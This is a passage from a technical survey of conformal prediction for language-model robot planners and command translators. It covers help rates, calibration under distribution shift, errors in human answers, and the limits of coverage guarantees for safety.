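| KnowNo | Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LAP | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP | Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
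| LofreeCP | Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Binary | All four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No method's help rate was more than two percentage points higher for preference commands than for clear ones. With the GPT models, LofreeCP asked about preference commands less often than about clear ones. With Llama-3-8B, LAP reduced the share of commands that prompted a question from about half under KnowNo to 8%, but it cut questions about preference and clear commands alike. The overall help rate doesn't separate the two, so by that measure LAP would look like a large improvement.

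Two features of the test weaken its evidence against KnowNo. For calibration, AmbiK lists both mugs as correct answers to a preference command. If a set counts as correct when it contains either mug, calibration does not require the set to include both. The prompts also offer only four options and omit KnowNo's "not listed here" option.

The zeros for the GPT models may also reflect how AmbiK counts questions. It counts one only if the set has two or more options, whereas KnowNo's algorithm also asks about empty sets. Empty sets may have been common. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo's set was larger for the ambiguous command than for its clear counterpart in 27% of pairs. Since essentially no set had more than one option, the clear command's set must have been empty in those pairs. (By AmbiK's own definition such pairs should not count, but then the figure would have to be 0%.)

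The published thresholds suggest the same. The threshold for Llama-3-8B is 0.17. If this were q̂, an option would need a confidence of 0.83 to enter the set, so no set could contain two options, yet about half contained more than one. The value makes more sense as the required confidence itself. The threshold of 1.00 for both GPT models would then mean that an option needed near-certain confidence, which would leave many sets empty. But this reading doesn't fit everything either, because correct calibration would set such a high threshold only if the correct answers had near-certain confidence in about 80% of the calibration tasks, and GPT-3.5's low keyword scores make that unlikely.

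The keyword scores also have problems. With GPT-3.5, Binary found 69% of the keywords on clear commands and No Help found none, although both methods use the same prompt to write their one option. The equal help rates for clear and ambiguous commands with the Llama models are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on keywords or on a threshold of 1.00.

Some of AmbiK's preference commands may not need a question. Derner reused 171 of these pairs and dropped those that involve interchangeable tableware, since a sensible assistant would pick one and act. The coffee mugs could well be such a case. In a blind check, the labels matched AmbiK's for 34 of 40 clear commands and 36 of 40 ambiguous ones, so people sometimes disagree about what counts as ambiguous.

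### A guarantee for each kind of command

Even a correctly calibrated robot can have low coverage on ambiguous commands, because coverage is an average over all commands. If 80% of commands are clear and have 99% coverage, and the other 20% are ambiguous and have 60% coverage, average coverage is still 91.2%.

A robot could meet a 90% target without asking anything. If 20% of commands are ambiguous, each with two equally likely readings, a robot that guesses gets half of them wrong, which is 10% of all commands. If it gets every clear command right, its coverage is exactly 90%.

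Vovk's proof shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, a guarantee for every individual command would make the robot ask about nearly everything. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) look for guarantees that are stronger than one that holds on average but weaker than one that holds for every individual case.

The simplest of these uses a separate threshold for each group of commands, which helps with commands that have two equally likely readings. If nothing in the prompt favours either reading, a set with only one option is wrong at least half the time. An 85% guarantee for this group allows errors on at most 15% of its commands, so at most 30% of the sets can have only one option. The robot must ask about the other 70% or more, however confident the model is.

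Setting a separate threshold for each group takes more data. If a fifth of 400 randomly collected scenarios are ambiguous, only 80 are available to set the threshold for ambiguous scenarios. To be 99% confident of 85% coverage from a single calibration set, the builders have to calibrate on those 80 at an error rate of 5/81, or about 0.06. This raises the group's average coverage to 94%, compared with 89% for a group of 400, and leads to more questions. Getting 400 ambiguous scenarios by random collection would take 2,000 scenarios, or seven and a half hours of labelling at KnowNo's rate of an hour and a half per 400.

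Builders can save some of this work by deliberately looking for ambiguous commands, because the separate thresholds don't require the groups to be in their natural proportions. But the ambiguous commands they collect must still resemble those the robot will receive. Builders can also choose a different target for each group, such as 98% for clear commands, where a mistake is harder to excuse.

The robot also has to select which threshold to use for a new command, which is easy if the groups depend on something it can observe. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studies models that ask a series of questions before answering, as in 20 Questions. At each turn, the model picks the question expected to leave the smallest prediction set.

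Ideally, Chan and colleagues' guarantee would hold for each possible history of questions and answers, but there are too many histories. With 20 possible questions, five turns allow 3.2 million sequences of questions alone. They instead set one threshold for each number of questions asked so far, which is always known. Each solved case can supply histories of every length, so the same cases can be used to calibrate every threshold.

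Ambiguity is harder to observe, since a robot that could reliably recognise ambiguous commands would already know when to ask. Builders can train a detector and calibrate separately on the commands it labels clear and those it labels ambiguous, but the guarantee then applies to the detector's groups. If the detector labels an ambiguous mug command clear, the command joins a group of mostly clear commands, whose average error rate can again hide frequent errors on commands like it.

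## When commands differ from the calibration data

A separate threshold for each kind of command helps only with kinds that appear in the calibration set. Kantaros's group calibrated *ConformalNL2LTL* on delivery commands and then tested it on commands about sending alerts, greeting people and exploring. It translated only about four in five of these correctly and rarely asked the user for help.

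### From deliveries to greetings and alerts

The group wrote 200 new commands, each paired with a correct formula, for three kinds of task. In communication tasks, the robot sends sensor data, relays messages, waits for confirmations and triggers alerts. In tasks with people, it answers questions, displays greetings and plays animations or audio. In exploration tasks, it goes to a region, explores and checks whether its map is still uncertain. The prompt contained naming rules for the new propositions, such as send_data. The proportions of easy, medium and hard commands were the same as in the delivery set (36.5%, 44% and 19.5%), so the number of propositions per formula can't explain the results.

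For each target, the group tested 20 new commands and repeated this ten times. The table compares the results with the earlier ones for delivery commands.

| Target | Success, delivery | Success, new activities | Commands with a question, delivery | Commands with a question, new activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 79.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 80.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 84.5% | 4% | 6% |

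With 200 translations per target, a measured rate of 79.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 73% to 85%, and a measured rate of 84.5% with a true rate of about 79% to 89%. All three shortfalls are therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement from 79.5% to 84.5% under the strictest target could be due to chance.

Errors increased much more than questions did. At the 99% target, the failure rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.76% to 15.5%, while the share of commands that led to a question rose from 4% to 6%. The second increase, from 8 to 12 commands in 200, could easily be due to chance. At the 95% target, 41 of the 200 translations failed and the system asked the user about only 7 commands, so at least 34 translations failed without a question.

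The system asks for help when a model's answers disagree, so it can miss an error that the model repeats every time. One of the new commands tells the robot to play an animation, "say hello" and then answer a question. The robot's skills include detecting a person's hello and displaying a greeting, but not saying hello. If the dataset's formula uses display_greeting and GPT-4o returns hello in all ten queries, the system adds the wrong proposition without asking. The screen for unfamiliar commands in Wang and colleagues' SCP-NL2TL could stop some of these commands before translation.

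The published figures do not separate halted translations from wrong formulas, although only a wrong formula can send the robot on the wrong mission. The algorithm halts if GPT-4o's set is empty or if the two models' sets have no symbol in common. The group reports that most errors came from steps where one or both sets lacked the correct symbol, but this can lead to either a halt or a wrong formula.

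The printed algorithm also stops if the correct symbol is missing after it intersects the two sets, even if exactly one symbol remains. A robot could not make this check alone because it requires knowing the correct symbol, and the system does not ask the user when one symbol remains. In ordinary use, it would add the remaining symbol and continue.

A shift does not always reduce coverage. The group also tested *CoFineLLM* on missions from a different distribution, including some in a miniature town with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Coverage stayed at the 95% target with the threshold from the original missions. The demonstration mission still involved carrying one object to another, much like the training missions, which may explain why coverage did not fall.

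### What changes between calibration and use

Several common changes can break exchangeability:

- **New tasks or rooms.** The robot receives commands about activities or objects that were rare or absent in the calibration set.
- **A different user.** Someone who reads "while" differently from the people who labelled the delivery commands needs a different formula for the same words.
- **A new model or new settings.** A provider may update a model, or builders may edit the prompt or change the number of queries.
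- **Earlier mistakes.** The guarantee already counts a mission with a wrong move as a failure, but the mistake can affect the next mission too. If a mango is still on the wrong plate, the next command starts from surroundings that no calibration scenario contained.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that coverage can fall below the target in one setting even when the average over settings is above it. One test used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, compressed to 4-bit numbers, with a coverage target of 70%. With mismatched calibration settings, average coverage was 11 to 15 percentage points above the target. In the worst mismatch, coverage was 9.9 points below the target for the smallest model and within a point of it for the two larger ones.

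The remedy depends on what has changed. If builders switch to a new model, they can run their stored commands through it and compute a new threshold. For a translator, this requires little new labelling because the correct formulas stay the same, but for KnowNo, someone has to label the new model's options. If users mean something different by the same words, some of the stored answers are wrong, and someone has to label them again.

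### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derive a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of shift. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For ordinary conformal prediction, the bound is

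coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/(N + 1)

The N + 1 scores form a list, with the new scenario's score last. Swapping the new scenario with calibration scenario i gives a second list, and dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the two lists. If no swap changes the distribution, every dᵢ is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

The proof extends the rank argument. Among any N + 1 scores, at most a fraction ε exceed the (1 − ε)-quantile of those scores. The probability that the new score exceeds this quantile is at most the probability that score i does, plus dᵢ. Averaging this inequality over all N + 1 positions gives the bound.

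Suppose a robot has 400 calibration scenarios and an 85% target, and 10% of its new commands are of a kind that never occurs in calibration. The distance between the old and new distributions is then 0.1. For independent scenarios, Barber and colleagues show that a distance of d between single scenarios gives a swap distance of at most 2d − d², here 0.19. The bound guarantees only 85% − 19% = 66% coverage. This is pessimistic, because even if the robot failed on every unfamiliar command, it would still have at least 85% coverage on the other 90%, or at least 76.5% overall.

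*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that for a single shift like this one, coverage falls by at most d itself. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' shares of scores below the same cut-off. This distance is often much smaller than total variation. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound allows a coverage loss of more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing, while the new bound still supports 90% coverage.

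The bound also depends on whether builders measure the distance between commands or between scores. No greeting command appears among the delivery commands, so the distance between the two kinds of command is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The scores can be much closer, because a model may be equally confident about both kinds. Barber and colleagues therefore state their main result in terms of scores. In the ConformalNL2LTL test, the fall from 95% to 79.5% implies a distance between scores of at least about 0.155, before allowing for sampling error.

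To measure the distance between scores directly, builders need correct answers for the new commands, and if they have those, they can recalibrate instead. The group, for example, had 200 labelled commands about the new activities, as many as it used for calibration. The bound is more useful for explaining why small shifts do little damage than for certifying a particular robot.

Barber and colleagues also let builders give older or less relevant scenarios a lower weight, wᵢ, between 0 and 1. The most that coverage can fall is then

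(w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N)/(1 + w₁ + … + w_N)

Suppose a robot has 300 scenarios from its old home, each with a swap distance of 0.3, and 100 from its new home, each with a distance of 0. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 22 points. Giving the old scenarios a weight of 0.1 reduces the possible drop to 7 points, but the threshold then depends mostly on the 100 new scenarios. The builders must choose the weights before they see the scores. Barber and colleagues applied the method to electricity demand and election forecasts. No language-model planner or translator appears to have used it.

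### Reweighting the calibration set

If builders know how the mix of commands has changed, they can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration scenario by how much more common its input is in deployment. If an input has probability p(x) in calibration and q(x) in deployment, its weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). For a new input x, calibration scenario i gets the share

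w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x))

The threshold is the smallest score for which the shares of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − ε. The new scenario's own share is assigned to an infinitely high score. When all shares are equal, this is the same threshold as in standard conformal prediction.

Suppose that six of the nine scores in the bowl example came from kitchens and three from workshops, matching the calibration distribution, but that two thirds of commands in deployment come from workshops. Workshop commands are twice as common as before, and kitchen commands are half as common. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so kitchen scenarios can have weight 1 and workshop scenarios weight 4. The running total for a new workshop command is as follows.

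| Score | Source | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.30 | Five kitchen scenarios | 5 | 5 |
| 0.35 | Workshop | 4 | 9 |
| 0.45 | Kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| 0.60 | Workshop | 4 | 14 |
| 0.85 | Workshop | 4 | 18 |
| Infinite | New command | 4 | 22 |

With ε = 0.2, the running total has to reach 17.6, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and the robot asks more often.

If five in six deployment commands came from workshops, the weights would be 1 and 10. For a workshop command, the calibration scores would carry 36 of the 46 units of total weight, or 78%. That is too little for any finite threshold to reach the target coverage, so every option would enter the set and the robot would ask for help. With weighting, unfamiliar commands therefore lead the robot to ask, which did not happen in the ConformalNL2LTL test.

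Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a deliberately shifted test set and a 90% target. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% on average and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of calibration scenarios to roughly

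(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

In the workshop example, nine scenarios count as six.

Builders rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without correct answers by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage, but each input was only five numbers. A robot's input includes a sentence and a description of its surroundings, and estimating probability ratios for such inputs is much harder. Barber and colleagues also note that this method loses its guarantee if the weights are wrong, even when the calibration and deployment data have the same distribution.

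The method makes two further assumptions. The correct answer must depend on the input in the same way as it did in calibration, which rules out a new user who reads "while" differently. Every kind of deployment input must also be possible in calibration. If calibration included only delivery commands, reweighting them cannot make up for the lack of greeting commands.

No language-model planner or translator appears to use weighting. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it learns temporal logic formulas from recorded movements instead of translating commands. It first adjusts the learned formula on a small set of deployment data, then estimates the ratio between the two distributions and uses it in a weighted conformal threshold. The method may suit movement data better than commands, since a recording consists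 of numbers that a system can compare directly.

### A threshold for every nearby distribution

Builders who expect a shift but don't know its direction can prepare for the worst shift within a set distance of the calibration distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for f-divergences, a family of measures based on the ratio r, how many times more common each case becomes. The χ² divergence, for example, is the average of ½(r − 1)² over the calibration distribution.

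Suppose a threshold has coverage β on the calibration distribution. If the deployment distribution lies within χ² divergence ρ, the lowest coverage it can have is

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

or 0 if this is negative. The builders choose β so that g(β) equals their target, and then calibrate at β.

With the nine scores, an 80% target and ρ = 0.05, β is about 0.90, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.85, instead of the eighth. A divergence of 0.05 allows the share of workshop commands to rise from 33% to about 48%. The same threshold protects against any other change of that size, including changes in what users mean.

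Under this broad protection, a rise in workshop commands from 33% to 67%, which has a divergence of 0.25, requires calibration at about 95%. Nine scenarios are too few to give a finite threshold at that level, although weighting handled the same change with a threshold of 0.85. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method for not separating changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answers. If a robot's commands change but their meanings stay the same, the method protects against shifts that won't happen, and the robot asks unnecessary questions.

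Someone also has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues offer ways to estimate a plausible shift but describe their approach as heuristic. They cite an experiment in which other researchers rebuilt two standard image test sets by following the original procedure. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other, so builders may need to allow for some shift even when they carefully repeat their own data collection.

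Kantaros's group suggests robust conformal prediction as a remedy for ConformalNL2LTL and leaves it to future work. The group's results suggest that it would take many labelled commands. If a threshold with 99% coverage on delivery commands has at most 84.5% on the new ones, the χ² divergence between the two distributions must be at least about 1.06. To keep 95% coverage under that divergence, the builders would have to calibrate at about 99.9%, and they would need almost 900 labelled commands to get a finite threshold. This estimate is rough because of sampling error. If the true success rate on the new commands were 89%, about 440 would be enough.

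Even a robust threshold cannot add a symbol that GPT-4o never returned. The group does not report how many of the missing symbols were below the threshold and how many GPT-4o never returned, so it is unclear how many errors the method could prevent.

Robust methods are already used elsewhere in robotics. *When Environments Shift* (2026), for example, applies robust conformal prediction to safe robot planning in changing environments.

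### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

A robot that learns about its mistakes can correct its threshold as it works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use a working error rate, εₜ, that changes after every round:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target error rate of 0.15 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00425 and a correct set raises it by 0.00075. The rate stays level when misses make up 15% of rounds. If misses become more common, the rate falls, the sets grow and the robot asks for help more often.

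No assumption about the data is necessary. After T rounds, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

(max{ε₁, 1 − ε₁} + γ)/(γT)

The proof relies on the working rate never moving more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. When the rate is below 0, every option enters the set, so no miss can occur and the rate rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so every round is a miss and the rate falls. Because the rate stays within these limits, the updates must nearly cancel out over time, which forces the share of misses towards ε.

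The guarantee applies only in the long run. With the numbers above, the bound is 171/T, so it takes 3,420 commands to guarantee an average within five percentage points of the target, or almost six months for a robot that receives 20 commands a day. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces this to 360 commands, but the threshold then swings more between rounds. In practice, the method usually adapts faster than the bound requires. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict stock volatility and kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed error rate failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size.

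In the ConformalNL2LTL test, about one in five translations failed at the 95% target. If those failures were all misses and someone reported each one, a working rate that started at 0.05 with γ = 0.005 would reach 0 after about 80 commands. The system would then ask about every step where its answers differed. It would still miss symbols that no query returned, so the long-run guarantee would not hold without a way to add them.

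The main obstacle for language-model planners is missing feedback. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer shows whether the correct option was in the set, but when the set has only one option and the robot acts on it, the robot learns of a mistake only if someone notices and reports it. If it treats silence as success, its working error rate rises from 0.15 to 0.225 after 100 commands without a complaint. Its sets then shrink, and it may act wrongly more often without asking.

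No language-model planner or translator appears to have used this method either, although robots that move among people have. *When Environments Shift* cites SoNIC, a navigation system that uses adaptive conformal inference. Such a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be and, a moment later, senses where the pedestrian went. A robot that has put a bowl in the microwave, however, can sense where the bowl is but not whether the person wanted that bowl.

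## What the guarantee assumes about the person who answers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that every answer is right, because a robot that asks which bowl to put in the microwave has no way to check the answer. Ren and colleagues require the person to pick the correct option if it is in the prediction set and to halt the robot otherwise. They leave human error to future work.

*ConformalNL2LTL* requires a "benign user", meaning one who chooses the correct symbol whenever the set contains it. This requirement is about accuracy, so a well-meaning user who misreads an option violates it just as a hostile one would.

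Halting has no effect on the guaranteed success rate, only on whether a failure ends with a stopped robot or a wrong action.

### Judging half a formula

KnowNo's user chooses between plain sentences, whereas ConformalNL2LTL's user sees an unfinished formula and chooses its next symbol from a few candidates. Some of these symbol choices are easy. In one example from the ConformalNL2LTL paper, the candidates after "◇(" are p_red_box and p_green_bottle, and anyone who knows that "p_" means "pick up" can choose between them.

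Even that prefix is easy to overlook. *ConformalNL2LTL* itself translates "Never pick up crate 8" as □¬crate_8, when the correct formula is □¬p_crate_8. Under the paper's own naming rules, crate_8 means that the robot is near the crate, so □¬crate_8 bans the robot from going near it.

Operators are harder, because whether a symbol is right can depend on symbols that do not exist yet. Take the command "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1", and suppose the formula so far is

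◇(kitchen_2 ∧ p_bottle_3) ∧

If the candidates are □ and ¬, the user can safely pick □, which leads to □¬living_room_1. Picking ¬ could lead to ¬◇living_room_1, which means the same thing, or to ¬living_room_1, which keeps the robot out of the living room only at the first step. A lay user is unlikely to notice this risk, and even an expert cannot tell how the model will complete the formula after ¬.

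A translator could complete the formula for each candidate and show the user the results in English. The user would then answer a question about the mission instead of one about logic, although the English versions could contain mistakes. The paper reports the success rate and two measures of how often the system asks, but not how often a user would answer wrongly.

### What a wrong answer costs

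Suppose the person sometimes picks a wrong option although the right one is in the set. A mission can then fail in two ways: a set omits the correct option, or the robot asks and gets a wrong answer. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

success rate ≥ 1 − ε − P(the robot asks and gets a wrong answer)

In the kitchen experiment, the target success rate was 85% and KnowNo asked for help in 67% of scenarios. If 10% of the answers were wrong, wrong answers would affect 0.67 × 0.10 = 6.7% of scenarios, and the lower bound on success would fall to about 78%. This bound holds regardless of how the person's errors relate to the model's. It is somewhat pessimistic because it counts a failure twice when all the options are wrong and the person also answers wrongly.

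Each further question in a mission adds to the risk of a wrong answer, which weakens the guarantee. In the food-sorting experiment, KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions per trial. If 10% of answers are wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer is at most 17%, so a 75% target guarantees only about 58%. For translation with two language models at a 99% target, the system asked about only 4% of commands, so the bound would be 95% even if the user answered every question wrong. Under the same assumption, the bound would be 62.5% with GPT-4o alone, which led to questions about 36.5% of commands.

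A stricter target (a lower ε) makes the robot ask more often, so it may not make up for wrong answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, lowering ε by one percentage point improves the bound only if the rate at which the robot asks rises by less than ten percentage points. A robot that asks about everything can do no better than the person, who is right 90% of the time.

Builders can estimate how often people answer wrongly by asking the robot's questions to people whose wishes they have already recorded. If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the true error rate is below about 8% with 95% confidence. At a help rate of 67%, such errors could lower the robot's success rate by up to 6 percentage points. The test questions have to be ones the robot would actually ask, because those tend to be the hard ones.

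### How people use prediction sets

The 10% is only an illustration. The closest measurements come from experiments without robots, in which people classify images or texts with the help of a prediction set.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 450 people for a preregistered trial with three tasks. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of name in a Wikipedia sentence, such as "politician" or "sports team". They chose from 10 or 20 labels. One group worked alone, one saw the model's top three labels, and one saw a conformal prediction set. The sets had about the same coverage as the three-label lists but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

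People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given three-label lists in all three tasks, by statistically significant margins. On the emotion task, people with prediction sets got 59.1% right and people with lists got 55.4%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

Cresswell and colleagues then gave another 50 people larger sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. This group's accuracy was 56.9%. The difference in accuracy between the groups could by itself be due to chance, but accuracy also fell within each group as the sets got larger.

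The prediction sets helped people most when they contained a single label. A robot acts on such sets without asking, so people answering its questions would not get this benefit. People working alone also did worse on the cases that produced larger sets, so the robot's questions are likely to be harder for people than average, at least when they concern facts.

On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so the people who saw the prediction sets did worse than the model alone. A robot would lose accuracy by asking such people for help.

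Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Working alone, people got 76.0% right, while the image classifier got 84.8%. When the prediction set contained the correct label, people chose it more often from smaller sets, except on easy images, which they nearly always got right.

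Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They had 600 people each label 16 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a prediction set with a 95% target. On ordinary images, prediction sets led to lower accuracy than the top labels did. On images altered with blur, snow or frost, they led to higher accuracy, especially when the sets were small. Long lists may explain the lower accuracy on ordinary images, where about one in six sets held more than 15 labels, whereas KnowNo never shows more than five options.

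*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". A person who doesn't know the answer learns which labels are plausible, but not how likely each one is.

This problem mostly disappears when a robot asks "Which mug do you want?", because the person knows the answer and only has to recognise it, so error rates should be much lower than in these experiments. If the robot asks which bowl is safe in the microwave, the person may be guessing, as the participants were. The studies are a better guide to questions a robot asks because its model lacks knowledge than to questions about what the person wants.

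### When the right option is missing

The person is also supposed to halt the robot if none of its options is right. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the sets contained the correct label and let them choose any label, including one outside the set. The table shows how often they chose a label the model suggested.

| Task | Stated coverage | Answers from the top-three list | Answers from the prediction set |
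|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People rejected the prediction sets about as often as the sets lacked the correct label, but these averages do not show whether people rejected the sets that lacked it. If 8 sets in 100 lack the correct label and a person rejects 8 at random, on average fewer than one of the rejected sets would lack it.

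Other results suggest that people often follow bad suggestions. The image model did poorly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and phones, and people who saw its prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people who worked alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that people relied too much on predictions, even poorly calibrated ones.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared a system that forced people to choose from the prediction set with one that added an "Other" option for labels outside it. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. With "Other" available, they rarely gave the correct label when the set lacked it, and more often answered incorrectly when the set contained it.

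This comparison only indirectly measures how well people notice a missing option. Sets that lack the correct label are uncommon, so people had few chances to correct one. Some errors on sets that contained the correct label were wrong picks from within the set, which the forced-choice system would not have prevented. A direct measure would require the success rate on only the sets that lacked the correct label.

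Removing the "none of these" option from a robot's question would be a mistake even if it raised average accuracy. An experiment counts every wrong answer equally, but a robot acts on a wrong choice from its list, while a wrong "none of these" makes it stop or ask an open question. KnowNo turns its prediction set into a plain-language question, such as "The Coke or the Pepsi?" If "not listed here" did not pass the threshold, the question omits it, and a person who wants the Sprite has to object unprompted. Builders can avoid this by adding "or something else?" to every question.

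They also should not rely on people to halt the robot. If people always pick one of the robot's options, leaving out the correct one can lead to a wrong action even when the robot asks for help. In the kitchen example with 10% wrong answers, the limit on wrong actions would then be 15% + 6.7%, or about 22% of scenarios.

### Calibrating for people who make mistakes or change

One remedy is to calibrate on the final choice, including the person's answer. Conformal risk control, which SCP-NL2TL uses to accept or decline formulas, cannot do this directly because the final error rate can rise or fall as the sets grow. A larger set is less likely to omit the correct option, but the person is more likely to pick a wrong one from it.

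Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead search for the threshold at which people choose correctly most often. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many answers. They assume that a person who finds the correct label in a set would also find it in any smaller set that still contains it, and that a person who misses it would also miss it in a larger set. The system can then use one answer to infer what would have happened at many other thresholds, or about half of them if it tries the middle one first.

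Nobody can test this assumption directly, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. The method also requires the correct label after each answer. This works for images with known labels, but when a robot asks what someone wants, their answer is usually the only evidence of the correct label.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, limit a narrower kind of error, in which a person would have been right alone but answers wrongly because they must choose from the set. Under the same kind of assumption, this happens only when the set omits the correct label, because removing other labels cannot hurt. Larger sets can therefore only reduce this harm, so builders can use conformal risk control to limit it. They need only a record of what people answer on their own. Reducing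 harm can lower accuracy, however, because a threshold that keeps this harm rare produces larger sets.

A person can also change how they want a task done. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) presents ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn movements from a person who sometimes takes over the controls. The robot asks for help when its uncertainty about what the person would do rises above a threshold. In one test, a person used virtual-reality controls to teach a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard. While the person wiped in straight lines, the robot's uncertainty stayed below the threshold, even though the person's corrections were noisy. When the person switched to a zig-zag, the uncertainty rose above the threshold halfway through the task and the robot asked for help, requesting up to about 35 time steps of feedback in total. Two earlier methods, EnsembleDAgger and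 SafeDAgger, did not detect that the robot needed more feedback when it reached the whiteboard, because they did not calibrate their uncertainty to the person's current behaviour.

This robot learned from a real person's corrections, but the person corrected a continuous movement rather than choosing from a list of plans. ConformalDAgger also treats the person's actions as the standard, so if someone repeats a mistake, the robot would presumably learn it just as it learned the zig-zag.

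## Why including the correct plan does not make the robot safe

If someone wants the metal bowl in the microwave, KnowNo counts the robot as successful when it puts the bowl there, even if the microwave catches fire. This is true even if the person answers the robot's questions with perfect accuracy.

Ren and colleagues use the two bowls to show why a robot should ask, because the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. But asking prevents only some kinds of harm. The table lists six ways a command about the bowls can end badly.

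| What goes wrong | Example | How the guarantee counts it |
|---|---|---|
| The person picks a dangerous option by mistake | The set contains both bowls, and the person picks the metal one but meant the plastic one | It assumes this never happens |
| The set omits the right plan | The set contains only the metal bowl, and the robot acts | A failure, allowed at a rate of up to ε |
| "Correct" records a preference, not a hazard | The person says "the bowl", means the metal one and gets it | A success |
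| The robot carries out the right plan badly | The robot drops the plastic bowl | A success |
| The scene description omits an object | The plastic bowl has a metal spoon in it | A success |
| The command asks for harm | The person says "put the metal bowl in the microwave" | A success |

The error rate ε limits only how often the set omits the right plan across all commands, and these omissions can fall mostly on dangerous ones. In the kitchen experiment, Ren and colleagues drew commands uniformly from seven types, one of which was potentially unsafe commands, such as "Place the bowl on the stove, please". This type therefore makes up about 14% of scenarios. With ε = 0.15, the robot could choose the wrong plan for all of them and still meet its 85% target. A separate threshold for unsafe commands would limit errors on them.

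A plan can also achieve its goal in a dangerous way. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 language models on 1,044 hard planning tasks and classified their plans as safe, feasible but unsafe, or infeasible. In one feasible but unsafe plan, a robot cleans a television by pouring cleaning solution onto a rag, and the rag may then drip onto the screen. A calibration label that records only whether the person wanted a clean television would count this plan as correct.

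The missing spoon is a perception problem. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the text given to the language model describes all relevant objects. Their object detector often confused dark toy foods, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they avoided putting these on the table together. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calibrates uncertainty about what the camera shows separately from uncertainty about what to do. When perception is uncertain, the robot can look again instead of asking the person. This helps with a blurry object, but a confidence score for each detected object does not cover a spoon that the detector missed.

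### When the robot carries out the right plan badly

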